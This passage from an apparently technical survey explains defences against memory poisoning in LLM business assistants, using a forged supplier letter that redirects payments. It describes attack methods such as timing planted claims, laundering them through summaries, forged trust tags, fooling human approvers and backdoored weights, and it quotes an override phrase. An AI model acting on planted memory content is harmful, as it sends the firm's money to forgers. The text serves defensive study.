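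A forger will therefore prefer to announce a change. The letter then contradicts nothing in the assistant's memory about March, so a check that accounts for dates will find no inconsistency. *Updates in Answer Set Programming* (Osorio and Cuevas, 2006) builds on a principle called causal rejection, under which a newer rule overrides an older one when they conflict. The principle suits a program that receives only genuine updates.

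### Letting confidence decay

When nobody reports a change, an agent can still allow for the possibility of one. A simple method mixes its belief a little towards complete uncertainty after each session. If there are n possible values and λ is the retention factor, the probability p of a stored value changes by the rule

pₜ₊₁ = λpₜ + (1 − λ)/n

After k sessions without new evidence, this gives

pₖ = 1/n + λᵏ(p₀ − 1/n)

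With two possible accounts, a starting confidence of 0.9 and a retention factor of 0.95, confidence after 20 sessions is

0.5 + 0.95²⁰ × 0.4 ≈ 0.64

| Sessions since the claim was stored | Confidence at λ = 0.95 | Confidence at λ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| 20 | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 0.55 | 0.77 |

The rule models the stored fact as having a 1 − λ chance in each session of being replaced by a random draw from the n values. With two values, half of those draws return the old value, so λ = 0.95 implies a 2.5% chance of a real change per session. That is far too high for a bank account if the assistant runs every working day. If 2% of suppliers change banks over 80 sessions, λ should be about 0.9995, and 20 sessions lower confidence only from 0.9 to about 0.896. A claim about who is on holiday should decay much faster.

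Decay stops a wrong payment only if the assistant also requires a minimum confidence before it acts. Without a minimum, an assistant that pays the more likely account will keep paying account B indefinitely, because confidence in B approaches 0.5 but never falls below it. With a minimum of 0.8 and a decay factor of 0.95, confidence in B drops below the minimum after six sessions.

### Why age doesn't reveal a planted claim

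If a planted claim and a genuine one have the same age and initial confidence, confidence in them decays identically. A claim's age is evidence of poisoning only if attackers tend to plant claims at different times from when users and suppliers provide genuine ones. An attacker can choose the timing to avoid such a difference.

Decay can rank a forged claim above a genuine one. Suppose the assistant scores each entry separately, and each session multiplies the score's distance from 0.5 by 0.95. The user's statement about A started at 0.9 and is 80 sessions old, so it now scores about 0.51. The letter's claim about B started at 0.7 but is 20 sessions old, so it scores about 0.57. The less trusted source now ranks higher because its claim is more recent.

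A fixed lifetime removes an entry after a set number of sessions, which limits attacks that depend on chance. If a relevant invoice has a 5% chance of arriving in any session, the chance that one arrives during a planted entry's lifetime is 64% if the entry lasts 20 sessions and 23% if it lasts five. A lifetime of 20 sessions would also have removed the original planted instructions that Yang and colleagues found still working after more than 30 sessions. But an attacker who knows that the firm pays its suppliers at the end of the month can wait and send the letter three days before.

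Consolidation can also restart a claim's expiry period, if it rewrites the June entry in July and gives it a new date. The same happens if the system renews entries whenever the agent uses them, or if the assistant copies account B into a payment record. To prevent this, the software can keep the original source's date and give each copy or merged claim the earliest expiry date among its sources, as Motwani's system did. The software also needs a rule for what counts as fresh confirmation. A second email from the same address shouldn't extend the first one's expiry date, since the forger may have sent both.

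Expiry and truth maintenance can work together. The assistant could store "This account has not changed since the user gave it" as an assumption behind account A, with its own time limit. When the limit passes, the assistant stops relying on the assumption and on every payment instruction that depends on it. It keeps the record that the user gave account A in March, because that will always be true.

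### Checking a claim when it matters

Instead of guessing from an entry's age whether it is still true, the assistant can check it immediately before using it.

| Method | Forged claim about B | True claim about A | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed lifetime | Keeps its full strength until it expires | Also expires unless someone confirms it | The attacker can act before the deadline |
| Decay | Loses confidence gradually | Loses more if it is older | Needs a suitable rate for each kind of claim and a minimum confidence for action |
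| Check before use | Fails if the check is independent of the forger | Remains usable as long as it passes | Every check takes time, and some claims have no independent source |

For payments, checking before use is the best of the three because it doesn't depend on when the letter arrived. The check has to use an independent source. A call to a number the firm already had could expose the forged letter, but searching the inbox for the supplier's latest bank details would only find it again. Ordinary software should decide when a check is necessary, because the models that Li and colleagues tested often failed to choose to check when they had to act through tools.

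Decay can then help to schedule checks instead of deleting entries. Suppose a call costs the firm $10 in staff time and would reliably prevent a wrong payment. The call is worthwhile when

probability that the account is wrong × amount of the payment > $10

For a $5,000 invoice, the limit is 0.2%, so a call would be justified even at 99% confidence in the account. For a $200 invoice, the limit is 5%. If confidence in the account starts at 98% and decays at 0.9995 per session, the account would reach that limit after about 129 sessions, or roughly six months of working days. A letter announcing new bank details should prompt a call at once, however recently the firm confirmed the old ones.

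## How to quarantine unverified claims and what it costs

The owner can find out by phone whether account B is right, but may not call until weeks after the letter arrives. Under quarantine, the claim stays in memory, but software prevents the assistant from taking consequential actions based on it until someone confirms it.

### From the letter to the payment

In the supplier case, quarantine works like this:

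1. When the assistant stores "The supplier's account is B", the software attaches the label "untrusted, from an email".
2. If the assistant later copies B into a supplier profile or a summary, the copy keeps the label.
3. The assistant may still use B for low-risk work, such as telling the owner what the letter said.
4. When the July invoice falls due, the software refuses any transfer to B.
5. The owner calls the supplier on a number the firm already had. If the supplier confirms B, the software stores a new entry with the owner as its source, and the assistant can pay. If the supplier denies it, the firm retracts the letter and everything derived from it.

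The idea comes from computer security. In 1977 Kenneth Biba of MITRE published integrity rules for computer systems. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) sums them up as no reading down and no writing up. A program that handles trustworthy data may not read less trustworthy data, and a program that handles less trustworthy data may not write to trustworthy data. An assistant that followed the first rule literally could never open a stranger's email. Designers therefore either let the model read the email and lower the trust label on whatever it writes afterwards, or keep the email away from the model that plans actions such as payments.

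Releasing a claim is a deliberate exception to Biba's rules, and Louck lets only someone already trusted raise a claim's label.

The designer still has to decide which actions count as low-risk. Drafting a payment sheet moves no money, but if the sheet lists B without the label, the owner may approve the whole sheet and send the money to B. The designer also has to decide whether the assistant should keep paying A while B is in quarantine. If it does, the supplier may go unpaid when the notice is genuine, but if it stops, a forger can delay payments.

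### Labels the model sees and rules it cannot break

Motwani measured how well quarantine protects an agent and what drawbacks it has. Each of six models worked as a back-office assistant for 20 invented companies over 60 simulated sessions. In each run, the user stated 20 details, such as payout accounts, and another 15 legitimate details appeared only in outside documents. The documents also contained 30 planted items. Some contradicted the user, some supplied a detail the user had never given, and some were standing instructions to copy material to an outside address. Each model completed five runs and so faced 150 planted items.

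The models worked under three conditions. With no defence, memory entries had no source listed. With labels, the model could see whether each entry was trusted, but nothing stopped it from using an untrusted one. With enforcement, software outside the model also blocked actions based on untrusted entries until the user confirmed the value. The table shows the share of planted items that the models saved and the share that later caused a wrong action.

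| Model | Saved, no defence | Succeeded, no defence | Succeeded, labels | Succeeded, enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 100% | 93% | 67% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 53% | 43% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 45% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 43% | 28% | 15% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 25% | 23% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6% | 2% | 1% | 0% |

Without a defence, most of the difference between models arose when they read the documents. Llama saved every planted item. The other five models saved something from 34 of 290 documents that gave a blunt instruction ("Ignore the earlier setting"), but from 132 of 250 that simply stated that a detail had changed. Caution at this stage also affected honest suppliers. GPT-6 Luna saved none of the eight legitimate payout accounts that arrived in documents, although it saved 14 of 15 contact addresses.

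In all 990 cases where a model could see both an entry labeled trusted and one labeled untrusted and used one of them, it used the trusted one. A label would therefore probably protect the firm while the user's statement about A was still in memory. When only untrusted entries were available, Sonnet, Gemini and Haiku never acted on them, but GPT-6.1 Terra did in 145 of 214 cases. A forger would therefore have a better chance against a model like Terra by impersonating a supplier whose account details the user has never given.

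Enforcement removed this dependence on the model. The only attacks that still succeeded were against Llama, and in all of them the simulated user wrongly approved a confirmation prompt. Enforcement prevented hardly any further attacks on the three models that followed labels. But a firm can't know in advance how a model will respond to labels, and the next version may respond differently.

### Why every model landed on 86%

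Motwani then removed the planted items and reran the same work. The table compares the requests' outcomes under enforcement with the undefended result.

| Model | Correct without the user, no defence | Correct without the user, enforced | User confirmed a value | Model asked the user | Detail missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 100% | 86% | 10% | 0% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 100% | 86% | 0% | 12% | 2% |
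| GPT-6 Luna | 95% | 86% | 1% | 6% | 7% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 98% | 86% | 6% | 2% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100% | 86% | 0% | 13% | 1% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 89% | 86% | 0% | 9% | 5% |

The figure is the same for every model because the workload determined it. Each of the 15 legitimate outside details required one exchange with the user, the first time an action depended on it. The system then stored the answer as the user's own statement and never needed to ask again. With 105 requests that had a known right answer, the share involving the user was

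15 / 105 ≈ 14%

The choice of model affected only the form of the exchange. Cautious models asked an open question, while Llama proposed the untrusted value, which triggered a confirmation prompt. Sometimes the detail was missing because the model had never saved it or because untrusted entries expired after 20 sessions.

How often the user must be involved therefore depends on how many outside facts an agent relies on, not on how many requests it handles. If the same 15 details had served 1,050 requests, the user would have been involved in only 1.4% of them. This assumes that the details never change and that the user always knows the right answer, as the simulated user did. A firm whose suppliers often change their details would have to involve the user more often.

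The enforced system kept trusted and untrusted entries apart, which also preserved details when an attacker was present. With labels alone, merging entries could give the user's statements an expiry date, and the detail Sonnet needed was missing in 12% of requests, compared with 2% under enforcement.

At the end of each run, Motwani retracted every document that had contained a planted item. Without labels, 67% to 93% of the saved items stayed in memory, depending on the model. The agents had written them down as their own notes with no source, so the software couldn't connect them to the retracted documents. With labels, none remained. Some good memories may also have been lost, because the labels covered everything an agent wrote after reading an outside document in the same session, but Motwani did not count them.

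### Two independent sources or one approval

Louck's design lets the firm release a claim without involving the owner. A payment based on an untrusted claim can go ahead if two independent trusted sources, such as the firm's own supplier register and a confirmation from the bank, support the value. The sources must have separate operators and no shared data. Louck compares this rule to separation of duty, an older security principle under which no one can complete a sensitive transaction alone.

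If two such sources aren't available, the owner can approve the payment. The approval works once and covers one tool, account and amount. It lapses if the account changes before the transfer.

Louck tested this on eight models. Without a defence, they carried out 84% of direct attacks and 68% of attacks that laundered the claim first. With the defence, none of the 192 trials in any attack channel succeeded, and the system authorised every legitimate action that had enough support. This 100% is compatible with Motwani's 86% because Louck separately counted legitimate actions without enough support, all of which needed the user. In another test, removing the release step kept successful attacks at zero but reduced completed tasks from 96% to 77%.

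Louck also checked the design in TLA+, a language for describing systems precisely enough for a program to examine every state they can reach. The program examined all 3,270 reachable states of a small model with three memory slots and at most two sessions, and found none in which an outside claim had caused a consequential action without the required support. It also confirmed that every step from a safe state leads to another safe state. Louck extends the result to larger memories with an argument made by hand.

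The result assumes that the software labels every channel correctly and that the trusted sources are independent. In Louck's tests, controlling one source was not enough for an attack to succeed, but 67% of attacks succeeded when the attacker controlled two independent sources. Requiring a third source brought the rate back to zero. When two sources had the same operator, 67% of attacks succeeded if the software counted them separately, and none did if it recognised the connection. Louck recommends requiring at least three sources for large or irreversible payments.

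### A planner that cannot read the letter

*PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) keeps untrusted text away from the model that makes decisions. A second model with no tools searches the untrusted memory, and the main model receives only a handle, such as h₃, that reveals nothing about the content. If h₃ stands for account B, the main model can request a payment to h₃ without receiving B itself. A confirmation screen then shows the exact account number, its source and the user's original request. If the owner accepts, the software makes a trusted copy of B for use with the payment tool.

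Jiang and colleagues prove two guarantees. One, Action Integrity, is that every value reaching a sensitive tool is either something the user typed or something the user approved, character for character, for that tool. The other, Reasoning Integrity, compares two runs with the same typed input and the same random choices, but different untrusted content:

DT(run 1) = DT(run 2) ⟹ behaviour(run 1) = behaviour(run 2)

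DT is the complete record of what the software displayed for confirmation and what the user decided. The forged letter can change what the assistant does only if it changes that record, and it can do that only through what appears on the screen.

The proof-checking program Lean 4 verified both guarantees for sessions of any length. The proofs assume that labels reflect the true source and that the screen shows the real value. Action Integrity also assumes that the user means to approve what the screen shows. The proofs don't establish that a company's software matches the mathematical model or that account B belongs to the supplier, so Action Integrity can hold even when a user approves a forged account.

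An approval also lasts longer in PerMIT than in Louck's system, where each approval covers a single use. In PerMIT, after the owner approves B for the payment tool, the assistant can use B with that tool again, even for a different supplier's invoice. The owner gets fewer prompts, but a mistaken approval can affect many payments rather than one.

The owner can also hand the decision to a language model. In tests with four main models, no attack succeeded when the main model checked its own requests or when a small outside model did. This is weak evidence that the checking models can recognise poison, because only 0% to 10% of attacks succeeded even when the gate accepted everything. The reading model had sometimes already returned clean text or refused. The main models also rejected 9% to 14% of harmless values when checking their own requests, and the small model rejected 8% to 32%.

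### Following a claim through later summaries

*MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) cryptographically signs every memory entry and links it to the entries it came from. The signature alone is not enough because it only proves who wrote an entry. When the assistant summarises the forged letter, the summary carries the assistant's genuine signature, and the link records that it came from the letter.

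Each link from a parent p to a new entry c has a weight w between 0 and 1, which estimates how much p influenced c. The system numbers trust from 0 (trusted) to 3 (external) and applies the rule

trust(c) = the highest trust(p) among parents with w(p, c) > τ

where τ is a threshold. Ouyang and Hou prove that an untrusted label survives any chain of summaries in which every weight is above τ. The guarantee is only as good as the weights. Suppose they start at 0.9 and fall by 30% with each summary, giving 0.9, 0.63, 0.44, 0.31 and 0.22. With a threshold of 0.3, the fifth summary no longer counts the fourth as a parent. The system then treats it as trusted by default, and the assistant can pay B.

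An attacker could try to get the agent to write a note without recording its source. A stricter setting blocks sensitive actions that rely on an entry with no recorded parent. This stops the attack, but it also blocks sensitive actions based on instructions the user stored directly, because those have no parent either.

Tracking individual values makes quarantine much less disruptive. Ouyang and Hou compared two rules on 13 tasks that mixed trusted and untrusted material. The first rule blocked the whole action if anything untrusted was in the context, and no tasks were completed under it. The second checked each value separately, which allowed nine tasks to be completed and still blocked the attacker's value in all 13. In the supplier case, the first rule would stop a payment to A because the letter about B was in the context, while the second would allow the payment and could replace B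 with A if a trusted bill listed A.

These tests used scripted agents and fixed weights, so they show how the mechanism works but not how often it would work in practice. In a small live trial on six pairs of banking tasks and attacks, an agent deliberately made gullible carried out all six attacks without the defence and none with it.

### The cost of checking ordinary traffic

The checks themselves take very little computing time. Louck's takes about 1.3 microseconds per decision, and Ouyang and Hou's adds less than a millisecond. Defences that use a language model to judge each memory are slower and more expensive.

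*The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) measured how four defences affected accuracy and token use in ordinary conversations with no attacker. The defences were a filter for suspicious phrases, a check on where each message came from, a model that screened new messages, and a model that dropped doubtful memories at retrieval. Each set-up answered 255 questions three times. None of the defences detectably reduced accuracy, although margins of error of 2.4 to 4.6 percentage points could hide a small loss. The agent used 4.5% more tokens with all four defences than with none.

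The accuracy scores don't show how often the model that dropped doubtful memories did so without good reason. It withheld at least one memory on 14.9% of questions, and an audit of 50 dropped memories found good reason to distrust only two. Another 26 were relevant to the question, but dropping them turned a correct answer wrong in only three cases. In most of the others, the agent could answer without the missing memory. The firm's agent might answer wrongly if the missing memory was the only record of account A.

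Such comparisons are also easy to get wrong. An earlier version of Bhowmik's study attributed a 4.4-point loss to the same defence, but about two thirds of that loss came from running the defence on a different model from the baseline.

Bhowmik found only small downsides, but that result doesn't apply to quarantine. The source check never blocked anything, because every message in the data was marked as coming from the user, and none of the four defences included a confirmation step. Motwani's results suggest that the main downside of quarantine is the time it takes from the user.

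### People who approve without reading

Quarantine leaves the final decision to a person, who may decide badly. Motwani varied how often the simulated user approved planted values. When the user never approved them, no attack succeeded on any model. When the user approved half of them, 15.3% of attacks succeeded on Llama, 4.0% on GPT-6.1 Terra and at most 0.7% on the others. Llama was the most exposed because it proposed the planted value every time, while the cautious models never sent the user a planted value to approve.

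The 15.3% is also lower than a real firm might see. Under Motwani's rules, the user's own statements always took priority and untrusted instructions could not start an action. The planted items that reached the user were therefore mainly those that filled a gap, which made up one third of the total. If the user approved half of those, the rate would be about 17%.

Real people may approve more often over time. Motwani cites field studies of browser security warnings in which click-through rates varied widely and could be high. Motwani also cites Mitchell and colleagues, who argue that repeated requests from agents wear down the scrutiny those requests depend on. With no attacker present, Llama produced about ten prompts per 100 tasks, all for legitimate values, so an owner who had approved dozens of them would have little reason to phone about the next one.

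Even a careful owner can confirm the wrong account. If asked whether B is right, the owner might check it against the forged letter and answer yes. Motwani's system would then treat B as the user's own statement, which never expires. The prompt should therefore ask how the owner checked the account, and payments above a certain amount could require a second person.

Fewer prompts would also help. PerMIT can pool approvals across users, so that once enough people have confirmed an entry, others don't have to. In a simulation with 120 users, this cut the approvals each had to give by 38%. Many firms pay the same supplier, so they could share its account number this way. But a forger can send the same letter to all of them, and more poison got through in the simulations when reviewers tended to make the same mistakes.

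### Attackers who know the rules

Motwani's planted texts were fixed templates that weren't designed to get around the defence. Motwani warns that the undefended and labels-only results are therefore lower bounds, and cites a 2025 study by Nasr and colleagues in which adaptive attacks broke defences for which near-zero attack success rates had been reported.

Louck tested an attacker who knew the system and added forged notes such as "[Bank-confirmed]" to outside text. The attack failed because the software ignored the wording and judged the text by the channel it came through. An attacker who understands this would try to fool the owner instead of the software, and could do so without violating any of the proofs. The forged letter could include a phone number for "verification" that the forger answers, or arrive on the last day of the month, when the owner has many prompts to clear.

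An attacker could also seek several approvals that each look harmless. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that PerMIT approves individual values, not whole transactions, so the assistant could combine approved values in a payment nobody reviewed. They also leave open how well their checking models would resist an attacker who kept rewording a claim until one model accepted it.

### Wrong labels at the start

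All of these systems fail if the software mislabels a claim when it first arrives. If the owner copies the forged letter into the chat and asks the assistant to update its records, a simple system would label the text as the user's. PerMIT handles this case because it treats only typed text as trusted and labels pasted text untrusted. The summary buttons that Microsoft found are harder to handle because they fill the user's message box with text the user never wrote. The software would have to recognise that the text came from a link.

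Tools raise a similar problem. If the firm's supplier database has already imported B from the letter, an assistant that trusts the database will trust B. Louck trusts some tools if nothing untrusted went into the request, and relies on the second source to catch a bad tool. PerMIT labels every tool result untrusted, which is safer but requires the owner to confirm even values from the firm's own database.

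Karunanidhi points out that trust labels record the channel a memory came through, so a memory correctly labeled as trusted may still be wrong, and an untrusted one may be accurate. If the owner mistyped account A in March, quarantine would keep the error in place by holding back corrections from untrusted channels.

### Backdoors and limits on the action

Most memory gates check for values that came from untrusted entries, but a backdoor in the weights can produce the attacker's account number without any memory entry. Louck's rule first collects the untrusted memories that support the proposed account and allows the payment if there are none, so an account number produced by the weights would pass. Ouyang and Hou explicitly assume trustworthy weights and leave backdoors out of scope.

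The outcome changes if the software checks the payment against a list of approved values, as PerMIT does. The proof of Action Integrity holds whatever strategy the model follows, even if the model is backdoored. If nobody has typed or approved the attacker's account number, the payment needs a new confirmation, whether the number came from the weights or the forged letter.

| Source of the wrong account | Block values from untrusted memory | Allow only approved values |
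|---|---|---|
| Forged letter in memory | Blocks the payment | Blocks the payment |
| Backdoor in the weights | Allows the payment | Blocks the payment |
| Forged account the owner has approved | Allows the payment | Allows the payment |

That confirmation has to come from a person or a simple program, since a backdoored model can't be relied on to check its own requests.

A backdoored model limited to approved values could still pay the wrong supplier, pay the same invoice twice, or send information out through a tool that the designer didn't class as sensitive. PerMIT's basic version lets the model write its own text for such tools, including web searches. The firm would also need limits on whole transactions. The payment software could match each transfer to an open invoice, cap the daily total and delay the first payment to any new account.
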